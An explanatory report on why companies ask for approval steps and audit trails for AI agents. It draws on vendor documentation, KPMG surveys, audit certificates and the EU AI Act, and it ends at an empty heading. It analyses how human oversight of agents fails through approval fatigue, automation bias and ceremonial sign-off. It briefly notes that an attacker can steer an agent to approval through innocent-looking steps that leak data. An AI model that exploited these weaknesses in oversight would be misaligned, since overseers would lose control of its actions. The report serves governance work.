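# Enterprise compliance and procurement demands for AI approval steps and audit trails

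## Approval steps, audit trails and why companies ask for them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using software tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. Companies that buy agents often ask for approval steps and audit trails. An approval step, also called sign-off, holds an action until a named person allows or refuses it. An audit trail is a time-stamped record of who or what took each action, and on whose authority, which others can use later to reconstruct events. Often a law, a regulator or an auditor prompts the request, because the company that uses an agent is generally responsible for what the agent does. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 75% of large-enterprise leaders named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents.

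### An invoice on its way to payment

A company's accounts payable department receives suppliers' invoices, checks them against what the company ordered, and pays them. Microsoft sells an agent for the first part of this work, the Payables Agent in its accounting software Business Central. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, the agent monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, reads the details from each one, looks for the supplier in the company's records, and produces a draft with a proposed account for every line. Microsoft also scheduled a feature for public preview in January 2026 that lets the agent compare the invoice with the purchase order and the receipt for the goods, which accountants call three-way matching.

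A person must approve adding a new supplier and turning a draft into a purchase invoice. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent never posts an invoice to the accounts by itself. Paying the supplier is a later step. Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities* describes the review. Each field that the agent filled in has an icon, white for standard confidence and orange for low. The reviewer can open the icon to read the agent's reason, for example that the value follows the supplier's history. The reviewer then corrects any errors and clicks "Done", and the software records the reviewer's name and the date.

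The audit trail records the agent's entries under its own user identity, which keeps them separate from staff entries. A timeline shows when the agent received the email, what it extracted and what it decided.

Oracle, a rival supplier of accounting software, requires human review at this stage only for suspicious invoices. In its *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control*, software tests every invoice for anomalies. Invoices without any continue through validation towards payment, while a flagged invoice is held until a person cancels it, corrects it or overrides the flag. Both vendors can truthfully tell a buyer that a person reviews invoices before payment, but at this stage Microsoft's reviewer sees all of them and Oracle's sees only the flagged ones.

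### Grades of oversight

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for any arrangement in which a person takes part in a system's operation, and it covers both designs. For most purposes it is too loose. Four grades are worth keeping apart:

- Approval of each action. The agent proposes, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
- Approval above a threshold. The agent acts alone on small matters and waits on large ones. Ramp (2026), which sells payment software, gives the example of a monthly $200 software fee that clears at once and a $50,000 payment to a new vendor that needs human review. The threshold can also be a type of action, such as deleting a database, or a warning sign, as at Oracle.
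- Checking a sample afterwards. The agent finishes its work, and a person later examines some of it.
- Monitoring with power to stop. A person watches the agent at work and can halt it. Business Central has a button that stops all of an agent's active tasks, which nobody can then restart.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) uses a slightly different scale in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). At one end, a person approves every action. At the next level, a person approves significant steps, and at the one after that, only critical steps. At the other end, a person observes and may audit afterwards.

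Only the first two grades in the list include an approval step. A company can therefore move from approving every invoice to sampling one in fifty and still correctly say that it has human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the move to sampling need not make oversight worse, because a careful sample check is more effective than an approval step that stops nothing.

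### From a legal duty to a product setting

Legislatures and regulators hold companies responsible for results, such as accurate accounts, but few laws specify an approval button. A company's compliance and audit staff decide what evidence they would want to see, for example who approved a payment, when, and on what information. The purchasing department writes this evidence into its requirements and the contract, and the vendor builds a feature that will satisfy many buyers at once.

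Auditors' expectations have shaped a default in Microsoft's Business Central. When the Payables Agent adds a supplier, the software blocks that supplier from all processing until a person lifts the block. Microsoft explains in its overview of the agent that companies usually approve a new supplier and its bank account by calling the supplier's finance department, and that in many places an audit cannot succeed without this step. The agent has no function for approving suppliers.

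Even guidance that is not law can reach vendors through their customers' contracts, including vendors that have never read it. IMDA advises companies to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that IMDA's framework also has companies allocate responsibility externally, through contracts on security, performance and data protection.

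However, part of a requirement can be lost each time it passes from one group to another. The auditor wants to know whether anyone telephoned the supplier, but a buyer working from a purchasing list is more likely to check whether the product supports approvals. A product with the right setting passes even if the buyer later switches it off.

It is also hard to tell how much of the demand comes from legal duty. Ramp puts the average invoice fraud at a mid-sized company at $280,000, and a company that fears such a loss has good reason to hold a large payment to an unknown supplier for approval, whatever the law requires. If approval steps persist in accounts payable, self-interest may be the reason. Cases where approval costs the company money and mainly protects someone else, such as a patient or a job applicant, are better evidence of the duty's effect.

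### What an approval costs and what a log costs

Microsoft limits its agent to 100 emails a day. If each email brings one invoice and a reviewer spends two minutes on each draft, the reviews take a little over three hours a day. At 10,000 invoices a day, they would occupy more than forty people full time. Waiting for review can also mean losing early-payment discounts, which Oracle counts among the gains from faster processing. The audit trail needs more storage at the higher volume but hardly any more labour, because software writes the entries.

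NIST's *Audit Trails*, a chapter in an older security handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that each entry record the time of the event, the user's identity, the program or command involved, and the result. It also recommends protecting entries from later changes with digital signatures or write-once storage. The Payables Agent's timeline does not meet these recommendations by itself, because administrators can delete old tasks from it and Microsoft keeps the agent's prompts and responses for only 20 days. A buyer who must explain a payment years later needs an additional record.

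Reading an audit trail takes more work than recording it. NIST warns that even the best trail is of limited value without timely review, and that people can almost never review a large system's records by hand in real time. But reviewers can read the entries later or read only a sample, and software can do much of the sifting. A company can even leave the trail unread until something goes wrong, which is why NIST compares this use of it to an insurance policy. Approval steps allow none of these shortcuts, because someone has to approve each action before it happens.

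A log can also show how an agent's actions combine. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step may be harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data. A reviewer who sees only the request to send the email can approve it in good faith, while a record of the whole sequence shows the connection. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that human approval is valuable but incomplete, that an attacker can manipulate an agent into reaching the approval through a series of innocent-looking steps, and that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments, but IMDA also calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

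If cost were all that mattered, then, companies would economise on approvals long before they economised on logs.

### Dropped, or kept in form only

A sign-off requirement can fail when a company openly removes the step or raises the threshold until almost nothing reaches it, perhaps because competitors without the step work faster. Vendors make it easy to remove steps. In the preview release of the Payables Agent, Microsoft marked some steps that it intended to make optional later, and users can now skip the verification of incoming emails to speed up processing.

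Box-ticking is harder to see. The company meets the requirement on paper, but nobody makes the check it was meant to secure, or the check does not work. Sociologists of organisations have studied this as "decoupling" for half a century.

The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal procedures because others expect them, and that having these procedures brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. The procedures often get in the way of the work, and close inspection would only make that conflict public. Organisations therefore keep the formal structure but let daily practice differ from it. Inspection becomes ceremonial, professionals work out of their managers' sight, and figures on results are no longer visible. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote. This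 can continue without anyone lying because it rests on what they called a logic of confidence, in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly.

Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not test it systematically. If they are right, decoupling should be most common where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. A job applicant whom a system has wrongly rejected may never find out, for example, whereas a supplier whom the company has failed to pay will complain.

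Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, people do not follow the rule. In means–ends decoupling, they follow it, but it does not achieve its purpose. Suppose a restaurant requires its cooks to read the refrigerator's thermometer every morning. If the cooks never look, that is policy–practice decoupling. If they read it every morning but the thermometer is broken, the food still spoils, and that is means–ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell argue that the means–ends form has become more prevalent and more consequential than the other. They say its effects include increasingly complex internal structures and the diversion of resources from an organisation's core goals.

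Both forms can occur with the invoice. A clerk may lift the block on a new supplier without making the phone call required by company policy. Or a manager may open every draft, look at every orange icon, click "Done" and still miss the forged bank details, because nothing on the screen would have revealed them. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they become less vigilant when nearly every request is harmless (approval fatigue).

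An audit trail helps far more with missing approvals, which leave a gap in the record, than with worthless ones, which leave the same name and date as careful ones. Acceptance rates do not show whether reviewers are careful either. Ramp reports that its agents issued 90,000 recommendations on approvals and that users accepted 90% of them. That rate could reflect attentive reviewers and a good agent, or reviewers who mostly click through without checking. For this reason, IMDA suggests that companies monitor response times as well as how often reviewers override the agent.

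Stricter enforcement may not close the gap between means and ends. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) compares four multinational companies' social responsibility programmes, using 81 interviews with managers. The two companies with the smaller gap had studied local conditions and adapted their practices to them, while the other two had concentrated on making practices uniform across the company. The study also draws on earlier work arguing that heavy compliance pressure can make means–ends decoupling more likely, because it leaves companies less room to adapt. The sample is small, and community projects at mining firms differ from invoice approval, but the finding gives a reason to doubt that a requirement strong enough to ensure approvals happen will also ensure they are done well.

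### Two questions and eight fields

It is unclear whether the duties that law, auditors and regulators place on buyers will sustain demand for sign-off and logging of AI agents' actions. It is also unclear whether sign-off, where it survives, will remain a real check or become a formality as more autonomous competitors gain ground.

Eight fields help explain why companies ask for approval steps and audit trails: procurement and certification, the EU AI Act, financial controls, securities trading, drug manufacturing, health insurance, decisions about workers, and coding agents. Some had rules on approvals and records long before AI agents existed, and others are only now writing them. A comparison has to cover who imposes the duty in each field, who checks that companies fulfil it, and what the human reviewer does in practice. It also has to track approvals and logs separately, because a field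 can drop its approvals and still keep all its logs.

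## Vendor questionnaires, contracts and certificates

A company can state its demands on AI agents in a survey, a vendor questionnaire or a contract, but only the contract is binding. Surveys are the easiest to find. Every quarter, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveys executives at US companies with annual revenue of $1 billion or more about AI. The trade press has repeated its figures on human oversight.

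### Two answers mistaken for one

KPMG's figures on demand for a human in the loop combine two different answers from the list it gives respondents, so they do not form a single trend. They seem to rise and then fall: 45% of respondents in the second quarter of 2025, 61% in the third, 57% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52% in the second.

KPMG's quarterly surveys track two answers about human oversight of AI agents. The first is that leaders are "not yet comfortable with autonomous agents" and would require human-in-the-loop oversight. KPMG (2025) reported that 45% of leaders gave this answer in the second quarter of 2025, up from 28% a quarter earlier, and KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) put it at 61% in the third quarter. The second is that "a human validates outputs but does not oversee each agentic action or decision", which 42% chose in the third quarter of 2025. KPMG's *AI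 Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) put this answer at 57%, and KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) put it at 52%.

| Quarter | Not yet comfortable, will require oversight | Validates outputs, does not oversee each action |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 45% | 25% |
| Q3 2025 | 61% | 42% |
| Q4 2025 | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | – | 57% |
| Q2 2026 | – | 52% |
| Q3 2026 | – | – |

A dash means that KPMG's summary for the quarter has no figure for that answer. Figures within a column can be compared over time, but comparing them across columns is meaningless. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The third-quarter figures of 61% and 42% add up to 103%, so at least 3% of that quarter's respondents chose both.

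The second column is more informative about approval steps, and it suggests weaker demand for them. Respondents who choose that answer have given up approving each action. KPMG's wording could still describe an approval step, in which the agent's finished work waits until somebody accepts it, but it also covers a check on work that has already gone out. Cybersecurity Dive reported the first-quarter result as nearly 60% of businesses planning to have employees validate each of the agents' outputs, and left out the half of KPMG's sentence about not overseeing each action.

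The samples are small. KPMG questioned 130 leaders in the third quarter of 2025, 237 in the first quarter of 2026 and 204 in the second. Even if these were random samples, the fall from 57% to 52% could easily be due to chance. The earlier rise from 42% to 57% is harder to explain by chance, although different people may have answered each time.

Answers to other questions in the series have also swung in ways that real changes in companies probably don't explain. The share of respondents who had deployed agents went from 42% to 26%, then to 54%, in three consecutive quarters. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) suggests that leaders had adopted a stricter definition of an agent. The same release gives the sample as 130 leaders, but its tables show 305 answers.

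A third survey item kept consistent wording for the longest period. At the end of 2024, 31% of companies would not let agents access sensitive data without human oversight, according to KPMG (2026). The share was 52%, 45%, 63% and 60% in the four quarters of 2025.

KPMG's online summary for the third quarter of 2026 omitted the two human-in-the-loop answers. It reported that 49% of organisations had defined high-risk scenarios in which an agent may not decide autonomously, while 43% had chosen a similar answer two quarters earlier. Over the same period, the share developing or deploying multi-agent systems rose from 6% to 25%. The share of leaders who trusted their ability to manage AI risks at scale rose from 57% to 73% in one quarter. Taken together, the survey results are consistent with companies reserving certain decisions for people and checking agents' results in other cases, which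 is closer to requiring approval above a threshold than to requiring it for everything.

### How much the survey can prove

KPMG asked which measures leaders were considering for the next six to twelve months. Their answers are not contractual commitments, and nobody checks later whether the reviewers exist. The list also does not mention law, auditors or regulators as reasons, so the results cannot show whether leaders were responding to a legal duty or acting out of ordinary caution about new software.

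In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q4 2025 Pulse Survey* (2026), implementation speed (83%) ranked above security, compliance and auditability (75%) among the requirements for deploying agents. An approval step slows an agent down, so many of the executives surveyed want both speed and oversight, which conflict.

KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI governance services, including KPMG AI Trust, and builds agents for clients. Concern about oversight and faster deployment both bring it business, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. The interest is easier to see in its press releases than in its numbers. In *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), KPMG announced that 63% of leaders "now require human validation of AI agent outputs", up from 22% a year earlier. The presentation for the same quarter gives the figure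 as 57% and describes an approach that companies were taking over the coming months. KPMG does not explain the difference.

"Approval" can also refer to the decision to go ahead with an AI project. According to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), 61% of organisations had "approval processes" in place. In the underlying presentation, these are cost reviews that a company carries out before it approves a project, and they don't check what an agent is about to do.

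KPMG's data on reviewers are limited but discouraging. In the second quarter of 2026, 43% of leaders named human oversight skills, such as judging when to escalate a problem, as one of the biggest challenges in deploying agents. Only data readiness ranked higher. When KPMG asked what triggers a decision to override an AI output, even the most common answer came from fewer than half of respondents, and at least 29% said that overrides happen case by case without formal criteria. Rahsaan Shears, who leads an AI programme at KPMG, told Fortune (2025) that a "cognitive fatigue" had replaced fear of the technology as more people worked with it. This is one executive's impression, but it is consistent with approval fatigue among reviewers.

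In early 2026, 80% of technology companies and 47% of banks had deployed agents, according to a rough comparison of KPMG's separate samples of 100 leaders per industry. Legal duties could explain some of the gap, since banks answer to supervisors who examine how they control their systems and technology companies mostly do not. But technology companies also have more software engineers and more tasks that suit agents, so the gap is weak evidence that legal duties drive the demand for oversight. The figures also don't cover approvals once an agent is running.

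### Agents on the market

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) is a better source on the supply side than vendors' brochures. It documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, with 45 fields of information on each. Thirteen are enterprise platforms, on which business customers build and run their own agents. The researchers used public documents and corrections from the companies, but only four companies sent substantive comments. They did not test how the agents behave.

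A five-level scale grades an agent's autonomy by the user's role, from directing everything at the first level to approving at the fourth and only observing at the fifth. Enterprise platforms occupy different parts of this scale during design and use. While a customer is designing an agent, people set its triggers, permitted actions and limits by hand. Once the agent is live, it often works at the third to fifth level. On six of the thirteen enterprise platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Gemini Enterprise and IBM watsonx, an event such as an incoming email can start the agent, which then finishes the task without human involvement.

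In HubSpot's marketing and sales software, Breeze agents are set by default to wait for approval before acting. But an agent that starts automatically, for example because a customer record has changed, can run in the background without approval. If a buyer asks only whether Breeze supports human approval, HubSpot can correctly answer yes without mentioning this exception.

Microsoft's Payables Agent cannot turn a draft into a purchase invoice without a person, while Copilot Studio lets the customer decide whether anyone takes part. General platforms serve customers with very different duties, and Staufer and colleagues found that their makers tend to leave the choice of safeguards to the customer. Customers on such a platform can therefore remove the approval step if they no longer want it.

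Explicit approvals were more common outside the enterprise group. Three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents did so before high-risk steps such as payments. Five agents had a mode for watching critical actions live.

Although logging costs little, only ten of the 30 agents showed detailed traces of their actions together with the model's reasoning. Another six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed trace of tool use. For many enterprise agents, the researchers could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Even a detailed trace may fall short of an audit trail, because it may not record who authorised the agent's actions and is not guaranteed to remain unaltered until an auditor asks for it.

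Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that run autonomously, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, had none documented. On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Buyers may not be much better prepared. In Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey*, most organisations would have needed several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded approved cost limits.

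Compliance standards were better documented than other areas. Of the 30 agents, 25 had at least one on record, usually SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or FedRAMP, the US government's security authorisation for cloud services. Only three agents had third-party testing on record: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. For enterprise agents, two thirds of the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact were empty. HubSpot listed compliance certifications and named the firm that ran its penetration test, but published neither the method nor the results.

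These gaps are in public information. An enterprise vendor may give a large customer test results and logging specifications under a confidentiality agreement, so the lack of a public document does not prove that a feature is missing. Still, vendors publish what they expect to help sales. Nearly all of them publish certificates and very few publish evidence of how their agents behave, which suggests that buyers ask for certificates more insistently.

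### What the clauses say

Companies rarely publish their contracts, so the best evidence of the terms vendors face comes from published government purchasing rules and standard questionnaires from industry bodies.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda setting terms for federal agencies' use and purchase of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must, among other things, test these systems before deployment, monitor them afterwards, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight and intervention. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular system by giving written reasons. The companion memorandum, *Driving Efficient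 Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, directs agencies to seek contract terms that let them meet these requirements and keep monitoring the product.

Both memoranda leave the agency to decide what oversight is suitable and make it responsible for that decision. Neither requires a person to approve each action, so a federal buyer could comply either by requiring such approval or by assigning a trained official who watches the system and can intervene.

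In 2025, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission issued updated model clauses for buying AI. The clauses are voluntary, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version requires the supplier to deliver a system that automatically records events while it operates and that people can oversee effectively. Buyer and supplier list the specific oversight measures in an annex for each purchase. A careful buyer can use the annex to require that a caseworker read the file before any benefit claim is refused, but nothing prevents a hurried buyer from copying a general phrase from the last contract.

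Private buyers more often begin with a questionnaire. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and a matching questionnaire for vendors. The vendor itself states whether it meets each control and how. It can send one completed form to hundreds of customers, which saves time for both sides. However, the answers describe the vendor's product and organisation in general, because the vendor cannot know how any one customer's staff will review what the agent produces.

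All of these documents treat logs and approvals unequally because logging is easier to verify. A buyer can test a logging clause on delivery by running the agent and checking the record for missing fields. The same test of an approval clause confirms only that the system waits for a click. Whether the person clicking has the time and knowledge to refuse depends on the buyer's own staffing, which the supplier cannot promise. The buyer that wrote the contract is therefore responsible for keeping sign-off meaningful, and usually no outsider checks whether it does.

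### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

Large buyers do not have time to inspect every vendor, so they accept a certificate or an auditor's report instead. Similarly, KPMG's respondents in the third quarter of 2025 most often chose to limit the risk of agents by getting them from trusted technology providers. This approach, at 74%, was well ahead of any form of human review. Providers can use SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 to show that they deserve this trust.

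A SOC 2 report follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes its system and controls, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on them. The report always covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether processing is complete, accurate, timely and authorised). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also examines samples of evidence to assess whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

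Some of that evidence concerns human approval inside the vendor. If the vendor says that a second engineer approves each change to its software, the auditor may check a sample of changes for that approval. A change will pass this test even if the engineer approved a thousand lines of code after ten seconds.

A SOC 2 report can list controls that the vendor assumes its customers will operate, such as granting access only to the right staff. For an invoice agent, one of these might be that the customer appoints competent people to approve drafts. The vendor's auditor does not check whether the customer does this, so the report can be accurate even if the accounts payable clerk approves every draft without reading it. The auditors of the customer's own accounts do check some of these controls under financial reporting rules.

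The management standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out what an organisation needs to govern its AI systems: policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a routine for correcting faults. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. A certification body audits the organisation, issues a certificate that normally runs for three years, and returns each year for a shorter check.

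Here too, the requirements for logging are stronger than those for human review. One of the 38 controls deals specifically with event logs, which the organisation should keep at least while the system is in use. The accompanying guidance mentions human reviewers who can override the system as one way to pursue responsible use, but an organisation can choose a different way and still obtain the certificate.

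The certificate also applies to an organisation, within a scope the organisation defines, and does not grade a product. KPMG's US firm, for example, holds one. A buyer who sees the logo on an agent's website needs to read the scope statement to learn whether the certified management system covers that agent.

Neither scheme requires the auditor to slip a forged invoice among genuine ones and see whether the reviewer stops it, or specifies what share of errors human review must catch. Auditors under either scheme can find rules that the vendor's staff ignore (policy–practice decoupling), but neither scheme has them look for rules that staff follow to no effect (means–ends decoupling).

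### Who pays the auditor

Under both schemes the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds many faults may lose the client to one who finds few. Professional licences, reputation and the accreditation of certification bodies give auditors reasons to be strict. A field experiment in another industry measured how strong the incentive to be lenient can be.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state already required many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. Each factory picked and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories in two regions to a different system, which ran for two years.

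That system assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factories no longer paid them. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at randomly chosen factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Audits under the old system were mostly for show. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates in their chimney emissions, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over a limit. The factories then polluted less, presumably because an honest report to the regulator could have consequences for them.

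Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the main problem was the incentives rather than bad auditors. The experiment cannot show which incentive mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together.

The comparison with software certificates has limits. A SOC 2 auditor risks losing a professional licence, and large customers sometimes read the report closely and ask questions, which the neighbours of a Gujarati factory could not do. But no instrument can measure the true quality of a company's human reviews, whereas a second engineer could expose a false factory reading by taking the same physical measurement again.

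Paying AI auditors from a common fund would probably make reports on existing criteria more honest, but the reports still wouldn't show how attentive reviewers are. To extend the Gujarat method to approval steps, someone would first have to create an equivalent of its second measurement by planting a known number of bad invoices or wrongful refusals in the reviewers' queue, without warning, and counting how many they stop. A buyer could write the right to run this test into a contract, but it would be testing its own employees and paying for any problems it found.

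## The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and logs

Contracts and certificates mostly let the buyer decide how closely people supervise an agent. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets some requirements for this supervision by law. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, and are divided between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses the system and, in business, is usually the company that bought it. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the law by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

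The duties on oversight and logs do not apply yet. Six days before they were due to start, an amendment moved the date for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Because nobody has had to comply yet, the wording of the law and the drafts that interpret it are better evidence of what the duties require than current practice is.

### Oversight without approval

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended in July 2026, the system must enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

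- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

The list does not include approving each action, and the power to reverse an output suggests that the output may already have taken effect. Having a person monitor an agent and able to stop it could therefore satisfy Article 14. The oversight must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider is the first to judge whether this calls for advance approval, but an authority could conclude that an irreversible action needs it.

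The Act requires human approval for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most obvious uses.

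The AI Act names automation bias, though statutes rarely name psychological effects. The duty is modest because it concerns only awareness of the bias. A provider might try to meet it with a warning in the manual, which may do little for a tired reviewer. Experiments on reviewers' attention can test whether such warnings help.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This fills a gap in purchasing contracts, because vendors cannot promise anything about the buyer's staff. However, Article 26 sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer, minimum time per case or share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer with one trained recruiter for 5,000 applications a week could argue that it complies, and an authority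 could answer that the recruiter lacks the necessary support.

### At least six months of logs

The Act's rules on logs are firmer. Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs must help identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers.

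The phrase "under their control" matters for agents that run in a vendor's cloud, because the vendor may hold most of the record. A buyer that wants to investigate a decision needs a contract that gives it access to that record. Retention settings may also need to change. Microsoft keeps the Payables Agent's prompts and responses for 20 days, which would be too short for a high-risk system if the required logs included them.

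Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act requires logs to name an approver only for these systems, for which it also requires approval. A recruitment system's log could meet Article 12 but fall short of an audit trail because it doesn't show which recruiter looked at an application, or whether anyone did.

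Kaptein and colleagues propose a fuller record for agents. At each step, their software would log the proposed action, the company rules it checked, the version of those rules in force and the resulting decision. An investigator could then see why the software did or did not call in a person. But such a log would contain the sensitive data it is meant to protect. They suggest keeping the decisions widely available for audit and restricting access to the underlying content.

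### The exemption for preparatory work

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed within each area count. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

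Article 6(3) exempts some of the listed systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a person's completed work, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepare for an assessment. The provider judges whether its own system qualifies and must document its reasons. A system that profiles people cannot qualify.

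This exemption gives vendors a reason to keep a person nominally in charge. If a vendor's software "only prepares the file" and a caseworker decides, the vendor may escape the high-risk duties altogether. The caseworker's employer then has no duty under Article 26 to ensure that the caseworker is competent and has the authority to disagree. The exemption therefore removes rules that would help ensure that a person really decides, which is the assumption it rests on.

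The European Commission has tried to narrow this exemption. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A person's role matters only as evidence of what the system itself does. For example, software that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, but software that recommends an outcome for a particular claimant is not, whoever signs the decision. The law firm Freshfields likewise tells its clients in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) that human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems and does not take a system out of that category.

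On this reading, the incentive is weaker but remains. The European Commission's draft states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Vendors still classify their own systems. An authority can overrule them and fine those that misclassified a system to avoid the rules, but only if it discovers the error. The draft says that providers must enter exempted systems in an EU database, and it encourages buyers to check there. A buyer who finds its vendor's hiring software on that list has good reason to ask how the vendor concluded that the software was exempt.

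### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose an agent receives job applications, copies the details from each CV into a searchable database, and checks professional licences against an official register. It then scores each applicant against the job description, rejects the lowest scorers, and schedules interviews with the rest.

The European Commission's draft treats the database, the licence check and the interview scheduling as exempt when each is a separate system. The scoring cannot be exempt, even if a human reviews it afterwards, because it evaluates a person's suitability for work from personal data, which is profiling. The draft also assesses linked systems as a whole if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, and it explicitly includes agents. The whole screening agent is therefore high-risk, even if its vendor sells it as four modules.

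The draft is not entirely consistent about agents. One paragraph seems to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system, while another allows it for components that are separable and do not feed into the decision. A vendor of scheduling software that a customer connects to a hiring agent would need to know which paragraph applies.

Another example in the draft is background-check software that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. An employer may exclude those labelled high risk before a caseworker opens their files. The Commission acknowledges that human review is "formally part of the process", but it classifies the software as high-risk under the Act because, in practice, the labels heavily influence who advances. It considers what reviewers are likely to do with the output, so giving them the final decision is not enough to avoid that classification.

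Once the duties apply, the employer must assign a competent overseer, monitor the agent, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using the agent. The employer does not have to make the recruiter approve each rejection. Under the AI Act, the agent could reject 900 of 1,000 applicants overnight, provided that the recruiter could effectively oversee it and reverse its decisions, though the GDPR's rule on automated decisions may require more. But the recruiter can reverse a wrongful rejection only after finding it, and has the least reason to open the files of the lowest-ranked applicants.

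### An agent that approves purchase orders

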